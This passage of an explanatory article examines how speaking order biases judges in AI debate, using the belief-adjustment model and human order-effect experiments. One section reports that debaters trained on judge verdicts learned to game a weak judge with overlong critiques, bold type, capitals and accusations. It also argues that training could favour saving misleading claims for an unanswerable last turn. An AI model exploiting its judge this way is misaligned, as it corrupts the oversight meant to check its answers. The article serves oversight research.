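# Speaking order in AI debates with alternating turns: what the belief-adjustment model predicts

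## AI debate and the problem of speaking order

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a game. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, to defend their own answers and expose faults in the other's case. A judge who knows less than either debater reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. In the original version, both debaters may give the same answer. Most later experiments assign them opposing answers, one true and one false, so that the experimenters can count how often the judge picks the true answer.

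The judge can be a person or a language model. Today's debaters are not always much more capable than their judges, so experimenters often have to create a gap in knowledge or ability. Some let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, and others choose a less capable model as judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

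The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters can see. The honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, cannot accept this and says that the spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot, so the liar needs another explanation. Each new lie has to fit more facts than the one before, until the dispute is about a single pixel, which the judge may inspect. If most disputes go this way, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth persuasively, and a judge can supervise systems far more capable than itself.

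### One debate under two turn rules

Irving and colleagues also give a short example in words, a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again.

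Every turn in this exchange helped the debater who took it. This does no harm in the original proposal, because the debate continues until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. But experiments usually stop after a fixed number of turns. Alice would win this debate if it stopped after three turns, but Bob would win if it continued for a fourth. Irving and colleagues consider it a sign that the method is failing if the judge's opinion still swings with every statement at the end of a debate.

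The vacation debate uses alternating turns, which means the debaters speak one after the other and each has read everything said before. Some researchers call this format sequential. A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is one turn by each. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a typical version with human judges and detective stories. In the first round each side set out the facts of the case, in the second each accused a suspect, and in the third each rebutted the other. The final rebuttal is the last speech, here the sixth, which answered the fifth and could not be answered itself.

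With simultaneous turns, both debaters write their speech for a round before seeing the other's. In round one of the vacation debate, Alice would again say Alaska and Bob would say Bali. In round two, Alice would raise the passport, while Bob, having seen only her answer "Alaska", might argue that Alaska is cold in winter. He would have to wait until round three to reply that passports can be expedited. If the debate ended after two rounds, neither objection would be answered.

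Over three rounds of alternating turns, the second speaker can respond to three opposing speeches and the first speaker to only two. With simultaneous turns, each can respond to two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, describe the extra attack, together with the last word, as an unjustified advantage for the second speaker. Irving and colleagues had already warned that alternating turns might help or hurt the first speaker. They suggested simultaneous moves as one remedy, though these might make the game noisier or harder to learn. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters, adopted simultaneous moves because of the same worry, as did *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Alternating turns are still used, partly because some debates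 need them, as when a critic must wait for somebody to write a solution before criticising it.

### Primacy, recency and what Bayes' rule requires

Speaking order can change a verdict by changing what the debaters say, since the later speaker has read more of the debate. It can also change how much weight the judge gives to what they say. Primacy and recency refer to this effect on the judge. Primacy means that the same evidence moves the final judgment more when it comes early than when it comes late, and recency means the reverse.

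Calling either of them an error requires a standard, and Bayes' rule supplies one. Suppose a judge must decide whether a painting is genuine and starts at even odds. The result of a pigment test is four times as likely if the painting is genuine as if it is a forgery. A gap in the ownership records is twice as likely if the painting is a forgery. If the judge sees the pigment result first, the odds in favour of genuine go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the gap then halves them to 2:1. If the judge sees the gap first, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:2, and the pigment result then multiplies them by four, again to 2:1. The probability that the painting is genuine is 80% after the first piece of evidence in one order and 33% in the other, but it is 67% after both pieces in either order.

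Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, write the general form for a debate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + evₙ

Here ev stands for the logarithm of how many times likelier an item of evidence is if the answer is true than if it is false. Because these values are added, their order does not affect the total. Adding them this way requires the items to be independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. When one item alters the meaning of another, the size of each step can depend on the order, but the final probability does not, because the probability of having seen both items is the same whichever came first. So if a judge reads the same two items in both orders and reaches 75% one time and 55% the other, at least one of those judgments is wrong, and an observer can tell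 this without knowing anything about the painting.

The standard applies to the same evidence in a different order. Reversing the speakers in a live debate also changes the evidence, so even a perfect judge may reach a different verdict. Kovařík and Carey prove this for a toy debate in which the debaters reveal facts one at a time to an ideal Bayesian judge. The debater who moves second never does worse than it would by moving first, and sometimes does better, because it chooses after seeing its opponent's choice. This advantage disappears when the facts are independent evidence, because each side then reveals its strongest facts whatever the other does.

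An experiment by Irving and colleagues separates the two routes. Two debaters argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing three pixels each. The judge was an image classifier that received the revealed pixels with no record of their order, so it could show neither primacy nor recency. Yet the honest debater won 81.5% of games when the liar moved first and 67.4% when the honest debater moved first. The gap shrank to three points (90.4% against 87.4%) when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. A win for the second speaker is therefore not enough to show recency in the judge.

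Kovařík and Carey suggest as a rule of thumb that if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. They also observe that a debater who knows that no reply is coming can get away with bolder claims. A careful judge therefore has some reason to trust the closing speech less than an earlier one that the opponent had the chance to attack but failed to weaken. A recency effect instead gives the most weight to the closing speech, which is the least tested.

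### When verdicts become rewards

An order effect matters little to a person who reads one debate to plan a vacation, but it matters more when verdicts are used to train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who then criticises the solution. A weaker judge model voted eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won and Bob's was the rest, so six votes out of eight gave her 0.75 and him 0.25. If this judge had a recency effect worth one vote in eight, Bob would receive an extra 0.125 for speaking after Alice, regardless of the quality of his criticism.

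*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in human judgments, which enough sampling can average out, from systematic error, which a protocol has to withstand in some other way. An order effect is systematic. If a judge reads the speeches in the same order for all eight votes, the votes are all biased in the same direction, so collecting more of them would not help.

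Assigning speaking positions at random would even out the average reward, but debaters would still have an incentive to time their claims. A flat bonus for speaking last teaches a debater little, because it does not choose its position, but it can learn when to make each claim. If a claim earns more in the last turn than in an earlier one, training will favour debaters that save their most effective claims for the last turn, including misleading ones that the opponent could have refuted given a chance to reply.

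Debaters learn to exploit other weaknesses in a judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and Janzer's team saw Bob's criticisms grow longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long speeches. The team now expects this kind of exploitation unless the rules restrain the players. With a limit of up to 150 words on criticisms, debate kept the judge reliable for longer than training without a critic. But in a variant with a weakened judge, where Alice also got a closing rebuttal, she learned to fill it with bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob, even though the judge tracked correctness better with that third turn than without it. These results don't show debaters exploiting speaking order itself, but they make it hard to assume that debaters wouldn't exploit an order effect.

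### Speaking time, transcript place and answer label

Researchers use "position bias" for at least three things, and readers who confuse them can easily misread results. Speaking time is when a debater writes its speech, which determines what it has already read. Transcript place is where the speech appears in the transcript the judge reads. The answer label is the letter or number attached to the debater's answer, such as A or B.

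When debaters take simultaneous turns, neither speaks first, but one speech still has to appear above the other in the transcript. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's speech always appeared before Bob's, even when the two had written at the same time. A judge can therefore show a primacy effect even when neither debater spoke first. This is easy to test because neither speech in a round depends on the other, so an experimenter can swap them and ask the judge again without changing the words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, presented their simultaneous debates in both orders for this reason.

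With alternating turns, an experimenter can't swap the order of the same speeches in the transcript, because a reply would then appear before the speech it answers. The experimenter has to run a new debate with the speakers reversed, which produces new speeches. This changes both when each debater speaks and where their speeches appear in the transcript, so any difference in the verdicts could come from how the judge weighs the speeches, from what the debaters did differently, or from both.

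Answer labels can also bias the judge. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that language-model judges often favoured the answer in one particular position, first or second, and did so more in debates than in other formats. If the debater defending answer A always opens, a judge that favours the letter A will look the same as a judge with primacy. Assigning labels independently of speaking position separates the two effects. Differences between stories can also confound the results. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, the true side opened in two of the four stories and spoke second in the other two, so comparing the orders also means comparing different mysteries.

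The findings disagree about whether speaking order matters and which speaker it favours. Human judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, whereas the language-model judge in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues favoured the second speaker, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between alternating and simultaneous turns. One possible explanation is that judges' tasks differ between protocols. The belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992, predicts primacy under some conditions and recency under others, depending on how often people must state an opinion, how long the series of evidence is and how complex each item is. All three vary between debate protocols. The questions are which debater the model predicts each protocol will favour,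 whether real judges behave as it predicts, and when speaking last helps a debater.

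## How the belief-adjustment model turns a sequence of arguments into a verdict

Hogarth and Einhorn's model represents the strength of a judge's belief in a claim as a single number and gives a rule for how each new item of evidence changes it. In a debate, the claim can be "answer A is correct". A belief of 1 means the judge is certain A is correct, 0 means the judge is certain A is wrong, and 0.5 means both answers look equally likely. Hogarth and Einhorn call the judge's belief before each new item the anchor. The judge compares the item with a reference point to decide whether it counts for or against the claim, then moves the anchor up or down.

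### The step-by-step rule

A judge who updates after every item follows this rule:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ₋₁ is the anchor, and Sₖ is the belief after item number k. The term s(xₖ) stands for the judge's own reading of the item, R is the reference point, and wₖ is a weight that sets how far the judge moves. The weight depends on where the anchor already stands:

- wₖ = α Sₖ₋₁ if the item counts against the claim, so that s(xₖ) is below R
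- wₖ = β (1 − Sₖ₋₁) if the item counts for the claim, so that s(xₖ) is above R

The constants α and β are the judge's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively, and both lie between 0 and 1. A judge whose α is 0 ignores negative evidence.

Because the weight depends on the anchor, a criticism lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and a supporting argument raises a weak belief more than a strong one. Hogarth and Einhorn call this the contrast effect. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, also call it a surprise effect and expect it to matter for financial decisions.

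Suppose a speech against A removes 30% of the judge's current belief in A. A judge at 0.5 drops to 0.35, a loss of 15 points, while a judge at 0.9 drops to 0.63, a loss of 27. Evidence that takes a Bayesian from 0.5 to 0.35 would take one at 0.9 only to 0.83. The model's judge therefore overreacts to attacks on a claim that already looks strong, and this causes the recency effect.

Doctors' judgments show the pattern. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment in which Bergus and colleagues asked 315 physicians how likely it was that a patient had an infection. The average estimate started at 0.67. Among physicians who read the history and physical examination first, it rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after they read the laboratory results. Among those who read the laboratory results first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after they read the history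 and examination. The laboratory results lowered the estimate by 27 points from 0.78 and by 23 points from 0.67, about 35% of the current estimate each time. The history and examination raised it by 11 points from 0.67 and by 15 points from 0.44. The two groups' final estimates differed by eight points, although both had read the same file.

### Evaluation and estimation

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish two ways of encoding evidence, and the reference point R depends on which one the judge uses. In evaluation, the judge asks whether an item supports or undermines the claim. R stays at 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1, so even a weak argument for A counts in A's favour, whatever came before it. Researchers call this the adding form of the model.

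In estimation, the judge takes each item to indicate a value on the scale from 0 to 1, and R is the current belief. An item with a value of 0.6 raises a belief of 0.5 and lowers a belief of 0.7. The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the item's value, so this version is called the averaging form.

The wording of the question probably affects which encoding a debate judge uses. "Does this speech make answer A more or less likely to be correct?" encourages evaluation, while "How strong is the case for A, from 0 to 100?" encourages estimation, because the judge has to place the case on a scale and may lower the score when a speech falls short of it.

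The difference matters to a debater with one strong argument and one mediocre one. Suppose the strong argument is worth 0.9, the mediocre one is worth 0.6, the judge starts at 0.5 and both sensitivities are 1. Under estimation, presenting the strong argument first raises the judge's belief to 0.70, and the mediocre one then lowers it to 0.63. In the opposite order, the belief rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. A debater facing this judge should therefore stop after its best argument or put it last.

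Under evaluation, each supporting argument closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance between the current belief and 1, so it never lowers the belief, and the order of supporting arguments makes no difference. Two arguments that close 20% each leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the distance, so together they close 36%. Several arguments for the same side can therefore be combined into one item with a single strength, which allows a whole speech to be treated as one step.

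### Two opposing speeches

Suppose a judge who uses evaluation starts from a prior S₀ and hears one speech per side. The speech for A has effective strength *a*, which is β times its value s and equals the fraction of the remaining distance to 1 that the speech closes. The speech against A has effective strength *b*, which is α times the size of its value and equals the fraction of the current belief that the speech removes.

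If the debater for A opens, the belief in A develops like this:

- after the speech for A: S₀ + a(1 − S₀) = a + (1 − a)S₀
- after the speech against A: (1 − b)[a + (1 − a)S₀] = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − b)S₀

If the debater against A opens, it develops like this:

- after the speech against A: (1 − b)S₀
- after the speech for A: (1 − b)S₀ + a[1 − (1 − b)S₀] = a + (1 − a)(1 − b)S₀

The term containing the prior is the same in both final beliefs, so they differ by a − a(1 − b) = ab. The judge's belief in A therefore ends exactly ab higher when A's debater speaks last, whatever the prior. This happens because the reply to an opening by A's debater removes a fraction *b* of the judge's belief in A, including what the opening just added, while no reply follows a closing argument.

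With two equally strong speeches (a = b = 0.3) and a prior of 0.5, the belief in A ends at 0.545 if A's debater speaks last and at 0.455 if A's debater speaks first. The gap is 0.09, or 0.3 × 0.3. A Bayesian judge would end at 0.5 both times, because equal and opposite evidence cancels out. For the physicians, the belief-adjustment rule gives a gap of about 0.11, a little more than the 0.08 that Bergus and colleagues observed.

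A gap of nine points can decide a close debate. Suppose the truthful side has the better speech, with a strength of 0.4 against 0.3. With the same two speeches, it ends at 0.61 and wins if it speaks last, but ends at 0.49 and loses if it speaks first.

Starting from even odds against an opponent of strength b, the truthful side needs a strength above b/(1 − b) to win when it speaks first and above b/(1 + b) when it speaks last. If b is 0.3, these limits are 0.43 and 0.23. A truthful speech with a strength between the two limits wins if it comes last and loses if it comes first. The range widens as the opponent gets stronger. A closing speech with a strength above 0.5 wins against any opening and any prior, because it removes more than half of the belief in the other answer, which was at most 1.

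The ab term measures only the judge's recency and leaves out anything the second speaker gains by adapting its speech to the opening.

Unequal sensitivities to criticism and support can bias the verdict regardless of speaking order. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the judge reacts twice as strongly to criticism as to support. Suppose both speeches have a raw value of 0.4 and the judge tracks the belief that A is correct. The speech for A then has an effective strength of 0.2, while the speech for B, which counts as criticism of A, has 0.4. From even odds, A ends at 0.44 when speaking last and 0.36 when speaking first, so it loses in both positions. If the experimenter had asked how likely B was to be correct, B would have lost in both positions. An experiment that always asks about the same answer label can therefore show a bias for or against that label even when the judge has no preference between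 labels.

### One adjustment at the end

Some protocols ask the judge for a belief after every turn, which is step-by-step judging. Others ask only once, after the whole debate, which is end-of-sequence judging. For a judge who really does wait until the end, Hogarth and Einhorn replace the chain of small updates with a single one:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ [s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

Here s(x₁, …, xₖ) is the judge's overall impression of the series, and the judge adjusts the initial anchor once in response to it. This formula doesn't produce an order effect by itself. If the impression doesn't depend on the order of the arguments, a judge with a given initial anchor will reach the same final belief in either order.

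The primacy arises because someone who knows nothing about the question takes the first item as their initial belief, or anchor, and adjusts it once for all the remaining items together. Suppose a judge averages six speeches, anchoring on the opening speech and giving the adjustment a weight of 0.5. The opening speech gets half the total weight, and the other five get a tenth each if the judge treats them equally. With only two speeches, primacy is less certain, because the opening speech outweighs the other only if the adjustment has a weight below 0.5.

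A judge with a firm prior, such as someone who has already read part of the disputed text, has less need for the opening speech as an anchor. Primacy should therefore be strongest when the judge knows least, and debate is intended for judges of that kind.

### The table of predictions

A judge may update silently after each item even when the experimenter asks for only one verdict. Hogarth and Einhorn expect this when the items are complex. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado explain that holding many complicated items in mind and combining them at the end puts a heavy load on memory, so people update as they go and behave like step-by-step judges.

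Hogarth and Einhorn assume that the sensitivity parameters α and β shrink as evidence accumulates, because people tire or because each new item adds less when they already have a lot of evidence. Late items in a long sequence therefore have less influence, which pushes judgments towards primacy however the experimenter asks for them.

These assumptions lead to the following predictions. "Mixed" means that some items support the claim and others oppose it, and "one-sided" means that all of them point the same way.

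| Evidence | Series and items | Belief after every item | One belief at the end | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Short, simple | Recency | Primacy | The contrast effect acts at every step; with a single adjustment, the first item serves as the anchor |
| Mixed | Short, complex | Recency | Recency | Complexity makes people update step by step in both cases |
| Mixed | Long | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy | Sensitivity falls as items accumulate |
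| One-sided | Short, simple | No effect | Primacy | Steps in the same direction combine to the same total in any order; with a single adjustment, the first item serves as the anchor |
| One-sided | Short, complex | No effect | No effect | People update step by step, and the steps combine to the same total |
| One-sided | Long | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy | Sensitivity falls as items accumulate |

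The "no effect" entries hold for evaluation. Under estimation, even two arguments on the same side can produce recency, as in the example of the strong and the mediocre argument.

Debate falls in the mixed rows, where recency favours the second speaker and primacy favours the first. A short debate with simple arguments should favour the second speaker if the judge reports a belief after every turn, and the first speaker if the judge gives only a final verdict. If the arguments are complex, the second speaker should benefit in both cases. The one-sided rows apply when a single AI system argues its case to a judge over several turns, or when one speech contains many arguments.

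The table's "push towards primacy" is a weaker prediction than its others. When a judge updates step by step through a long series of mixed evidence, falling sensitivity favours early items, but the contrast effect still favours late ones. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the particular judge loses sensitivity.

Hogarth and Einhorn arrived at the table partly by surveying earlier experiments on order effects, which had found primacy, recency or no effect, with no apparent pattern. They sorted the studies by response mode, length and complexity and found that much of the disagreement corresponded to these differences. Because the survey helped shape the model, the model's fit with those studies is only modest support for it. Their own experiments were a better test. They gave people short scenarios with a possible explanation for an event, followed by items that strengthened or weakened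 that explanation, and varied the order of the items. Qiao and Lagnado note that, for complex material, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency in both response modes and observed it.

Later researchers have tested some parts of the table more than others. Accounting researchers took up the model with particular enthusiasm, since auditors have to revise their opinion of a company as documents come in. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington, 2005) reviewed this work across auditing, tax and financial reporting and found some of the results mixed. Most of the studies had varied one factor at a time, which is a problem because the table's predictions are mostly about combinations, such as what happens to a single final verdict when the items are complex.

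### Experiments with opposing evidence

The model's best-supported prediction is recency when people judge mixed evidence step by step. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) tested it in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, both by giving different people different orders and by giving the same people both orders. They found recency whenever the items conflicted, and more of it when the items lay further apart in value. The ab rule implies this, since stronger opposing items have a larger product. The effect persisted after training designed to help people understand the task and assess the evidence better.

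Another of their findings fits less well. In the experiment where the same people saw both orders, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on the distance between the two items, whether or not they supported the same side. Tubbs and colleagues describe this as contrary to earlier theory, and it does contradict the adding form, which predicts no order effect for one-sided evidence. The averaging form fits better. If the judge gives each new item the same weight w, reversing a pair changes the final belief by w² times the distance between the items' values, whichever side of neutral those values lie on. The people in this experiment may therefore have been averaging.

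Practice doesn't remove the effect either. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, had 40 students identify aircraft on a simulated naval radar. The students learned two facts about each aircraft, one at a time: whether it was on a commercial route and whether it identified itself as a commercial plane when radioed. They then decided whether it was friendly or hostile and were told whether they were right. When the two facts conflicted, the aircraft was friendly exactly half the time.

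After 50 rounds, the students had learned how often most of the clues were right. They then rated a plane that was off the commercial routes but claimed to be a commercial flight, stating their belief after each fact. Despite what they had learned, those who heard the plane's reassuring reply last rated it friendlier than those who learned last that it was off route.

In the 50 training decisions, the students gave one answer after seeing both facts, and the facts were simple, so the model's table predicts primacy. But Zhang and colleagues found recency for the same combination of facts. The opposite combination also leaned toward recency, but not significantly.

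### The jury experiment and the quantum rival

In the experiment closest to a debate, 291 students acted as mock jurors and read about fictitious robberies, larcenies and burglaries. They rated the probability of guilt before seeing any evidence, after one side's case, and again after the other's. The prosecution or the defence could go first, and each side's case could be strong or weak. *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors* (Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, 2011) reports the study, which was by Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer.

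The average rating was 0.46 before any evidence. After one side had spoken, it was 0.81 for a strong prosecution, 0.65 for a weak one, 0.39 for a weak defence and 0.28 for a strong one. In the adding form, these ratings correspond to effective strengths of 0.64, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.39. Multiplying the two sides' strengths in each pairing gives the gap between speaking orders that the ab rule predicts, which can be compared with the gap in the final ratings.

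| Prosecution and defence | Guilt, prosecution last | Guilt, defence last | Observed gap | Gap from the ab rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and strong | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Strong and weak | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weak and strong | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Weak and weak | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

All four pairings showed recency. When both cases were strong, it moved the average juror from slightly above even odds to well above them. The rule predicts the direction correctly in all four pairings and, using only the ratings after the first speech, comes within about five points of all eight final averages. But the real gaps vary much less than the products do. The order effect was smaller than the rule predicts when both cases were strong and larger when both were weak, so the rule predicts which side benefits better than it predicts the size of the benefit.

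The averaging form did worse. When Busemeyer and colleagues fitted it with four adjustable numbers, one for each type of case, it predicted a gap of 0.32 for the two strong cases, about twice the observed gap. In the version they used, the weight on a hostile speech equals the current belief. A juror at 0.75 when the defence begins therefore gives the defence three quarters of the weight and leaves one quarter for the prior and the prosecution together, which is less than real jurors gave to what they had heard first.

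Busemeyer and colleagues favour a rival model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, though they don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. The model represents a juror's belief as an arrow in an abstract space. When the juror hears the prosecution, the model rotates the axes to the prosecution's point of view and keeps only the part of the arrow that agrees with the evidence. Hearing the defence requires a different rotation. The order of the rotations changes the result, much as tipping a book forward and then turning it sideways leaves it facing a different way than turning it first. The order effect therefore follows from the model's structure, without a special rule for weights.

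With the same number of adjustable values, the quantum model's predictions typically differed from the twelve average ratings by 0.02, compared with 0.08 for averaging. The quantum model also ranked the conditions correctly, which averaging failed to do. Busemeyer and colleagues concede that they don't know how the two models compare in complexity, and a more flexible model can fit better without being closer to the truth. The quantum model also fitted the jury data better than the adding form did, but that result was less decisive because both fitted well.

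Trueblood and Busemeyer therefore ran a further experiment with extreme evidence, and the adding form had difficulty accounting for the results while the quantum model did not. The formula may explain why. Suppose the defence opens with a watertight alibi of strength 1, which takes the belief in guilt to 0. A prosecution speech of strength 0.4 would then raise it to 0.4, because the alibi does nothing to limit later increases. Under Bayes' rule a probability of 0 stays at 0, and most jurors would presumably see that a good speech about motive can't overcome a watertight alibi.

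Busemeyer and colleagues attribute the weakness to a more general property of the adding form, which gives an item the same strength whatever the judge has heard before. This is a serious limitation for debate, where much of the later material replies to earlier speeches. In the vacation debate, the point that an expedited passport takes two weeks has no strength until somebody has said that the passport will arrive too late. To apply the model to a rebuttal, an experimenter has to measure its strength after the speech it answers. That measurement includes any advantage the speaker gained by hearing the opponent first, and the ab rule can't separate that advantage from the judge's recency effect.

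## Judges who rate every turn and judges who give one verdict

Whoever runs a debate can ask the judge for a rating after every turn or for one verdict at the end. According to the belief-adjustment model, this choice can change the winner of a short debate with simple arguments, because ratings after every turn favour the last speaker and a single verdict favours the first.

Simple material produces primacy in some experiments. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers one at a time and guessed the average only at the end. Early numbers influenced the guesses more than late ones, as early personality traits had in previous research on impressions of people. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, attributes this primacy to attention that fades as a series goes on, and notes that it disappears when adults say each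 item aloud instead of only reading it. A debate judge who has to comment on each speech may therefore show no primacy, even when giving a single verdict.

### A recency effect that fades at the next item

Schlottmann tested both ways of judging on the same people, 80 children aged about six or nine. Some helped Santa decide how good a child had been all year by looking at four of twelve monthly cards, each marked good or bad. Others searched four of a city's twelve streets for treasure. After every card, the children gave a rating by pointing to a place on a bar. They later saw the same sequences and gave only one rating at the end of each.

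When the children rated every card, the latest card mattered most. Whether it was good or bad shifted the nine-year-olds' ratings by about 30% of the scale, compared with about 14% for each earlier card. For six-year-olds the figures were 50% and 7%. When the children gave only one rating at the end, the recency effect disappeared at both ages, and there was no significant primacy effect. Practice doesn't explain the difference, because it also appeared in sixteen older children who gave the single ratings first. The nine-year-olds' figures are close to those of adults who judged people from written descriptions.

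Adults also judge differently depending on how they have to respond. In *Flexible Use of Recent Information in Causal and Predictive Judgments*, Matute, Vegas and De Marez studied cases where the latest information contradicted what people had learned earlier. People either relied on the latest information or combined all of it, depending partly on whether they responded on every trial or only once.

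The children's recency was also short-lived. A card had extra influence only until the next one appeared. The model's step-by-step rule doesn't predict this, because it carries each reaction forward into the next anchor. If every new card received 30% of the weight, the last four cards would count for 30%, 21%, 15% and 10%, from latest to earliest. In the experiment, all cards before the latest counted about equally. Schlottmann concludes that a belief has a stable part, which reflects all the evidence, and a temporary part, which reflects the latest item.

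If debate judges work the same way, speaking second in an early round gives a debater little lasting advantage. The final rebuttal matters more because the judge decides while its temporary effect is still present. A pause or an unrelated question before the verdict might reduce that advantage. Schlottmann gives a similar reason for the lack of recency in a study of preschool children, who gave their judgments only after several other events.

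It may also help to show judges their previous rating. In an earlier version of the Santa game, by Schlottmann and Norman Anderson (1995), children moved a slider that stayed where they had left it. The latest card counted for about 30% of the scale among five-year-olds in that experiment, but 50% among the six-year-olds in the 2018 experiment, who had to remember their last rating. The children in 2018 who kept a finger on the bar between cards also showed less recency than the others. This evidence is weak because the two experiments differed in other ways and the children who used a finger may have been more able.

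### Rating a murder case piece by piece

Qiao and Lagnado compared rating schedules with material closer to a debate. They wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose convictions for murdering her two baby sons were quashed on appeal in 2003. Each side had four pieces of evidence. The 159 people in Study 1 read either the prosecution's or the defence's evidence first. Of these, 81 gave a rating after each piece, and 78 gave one after each side's full set. Each rating consisted of a probability of guilt and a verdict of guilty or not guilty.

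Among people who rated every piece, the final probability of guilt averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, and verdicts shifted in the same direction. Among people who rated each set as a whole, neither the final ratings nor the verdicts differed significantly between orders. The shift in verdicts matters for debates that end in a choice between two answers, because a recency effect in ratings does not always affect verdicts. Qiao and Lagnado contrast their result with an earlier study by Maegherman and colleagues, which found recency in ratings of guilt but not in conviction rates.

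Qiao and Lagnado recruited 95 people for Study 2 and analysed data from 93. Participants rated the first side's evidence piece by piece, then the second side's as a whole. The researchers reasoned that if late evidence gains influence only because people rate it piece by piece, the recency effect should disappear. The final ratings averaged 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, a difference that was not significant.

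With this number of people, that result is compatible with anything from a primacy effect of about four points to a recency effect of about fifteen. The gap could also be small because rating evidence piece by piece gives it extra weight wherever it appears. In Study 2, the extra weight for the first side could then have cancelled an ordinary recency effect. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need people to rate the first set as a whole and the last set piece by piece.

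Each set of evidence corresponds to a speech in a debate. Qiao and Lagnado's "end-of-sequence" group gave one rating after the first set and another at the end, like a judge who rates every turn. Their "step-by-step" group worked like a judge who rates every claim within a speech. Nobody in Study 1 gave only one verdict, so the experiment can't test whether a single verdict favours the first speaker.

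In the experiment, people who rated every piece showed stronger recency, which fits the averaging form of the model better than the adding form. Splitting a speech into four claims makes no difference in the adding form but can make a large one in the averaging form. If a judge gives 30% of the weight to whatever they are rating, one rating of the whole speech leaves 70% of the weight on everything before it, while four ratings leave only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. A judge might well give a whole speech more weight than a single claim, which would narrow the gap.

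### Following Bayes' rule at each step and still showing recency

Qiao and Lagnado also compared the ratings with Bayes' rule. At every rating, people estimated how likely the evidence would be if the defendant was guilty and if the defendant was not. One pair of questions concerned a finding that damage to a child's brain had occurred within hours of death. Qiao and Lagnado used each person's estimates and previous rating to calculate what the next rating should be.

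Among people who rated every piece of evidence, the average rating at each stage was close to what Bayes' rule predicted, with no significant difference at any single stage. These people still showed a 19-point order effect. Both results are possible because the test calculates its prediction from the person's own answers, using their previous rating and how strong they consider the new evidence. If people consider a finding stronger when they meet it late, the prediction contains the same order effect as the rating. Small errors may also have added up over the series, since the ratings taken together did differ significantly from the predictions. A debate judge can therefore update sensibly after every speech and still reach a verdict that depends on who spoke last.

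The people who rated whole sets showed the opposite pattern, with no significant order effect but a clear departure from Bayes' rule. When the defence came last, they ended at 50%, although their own answers implied 63%. The pattern is clearer in Study 2, where people's answers implied a final rating of 70% when the prosecution opened and 49% when the defence did, a primacy effect of 21 points. Their actual ratings were 55% and 61%. They reacted to the last set more strongly than their own estimates justified, which erased the primacy effect.

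Two errors can therefore cancel out and leave no visible order effect. But the estimates may have been wrong and the ratings reasonable, because, as Qiao and Lagnado point out, it is hard to say how likely four pieces of evidence are together.

### Court judges, lawyers and lay people

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) tested whether professional experience protects people from order effects. The participants, in Poland, were 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. They read summaries of six real criminal cases. In each summary, one half pointed to guilt and the other to innocence. Participants rated guilt from 1 to 10 at the end of every case, and in three of the six cases they also rated it after the first half.

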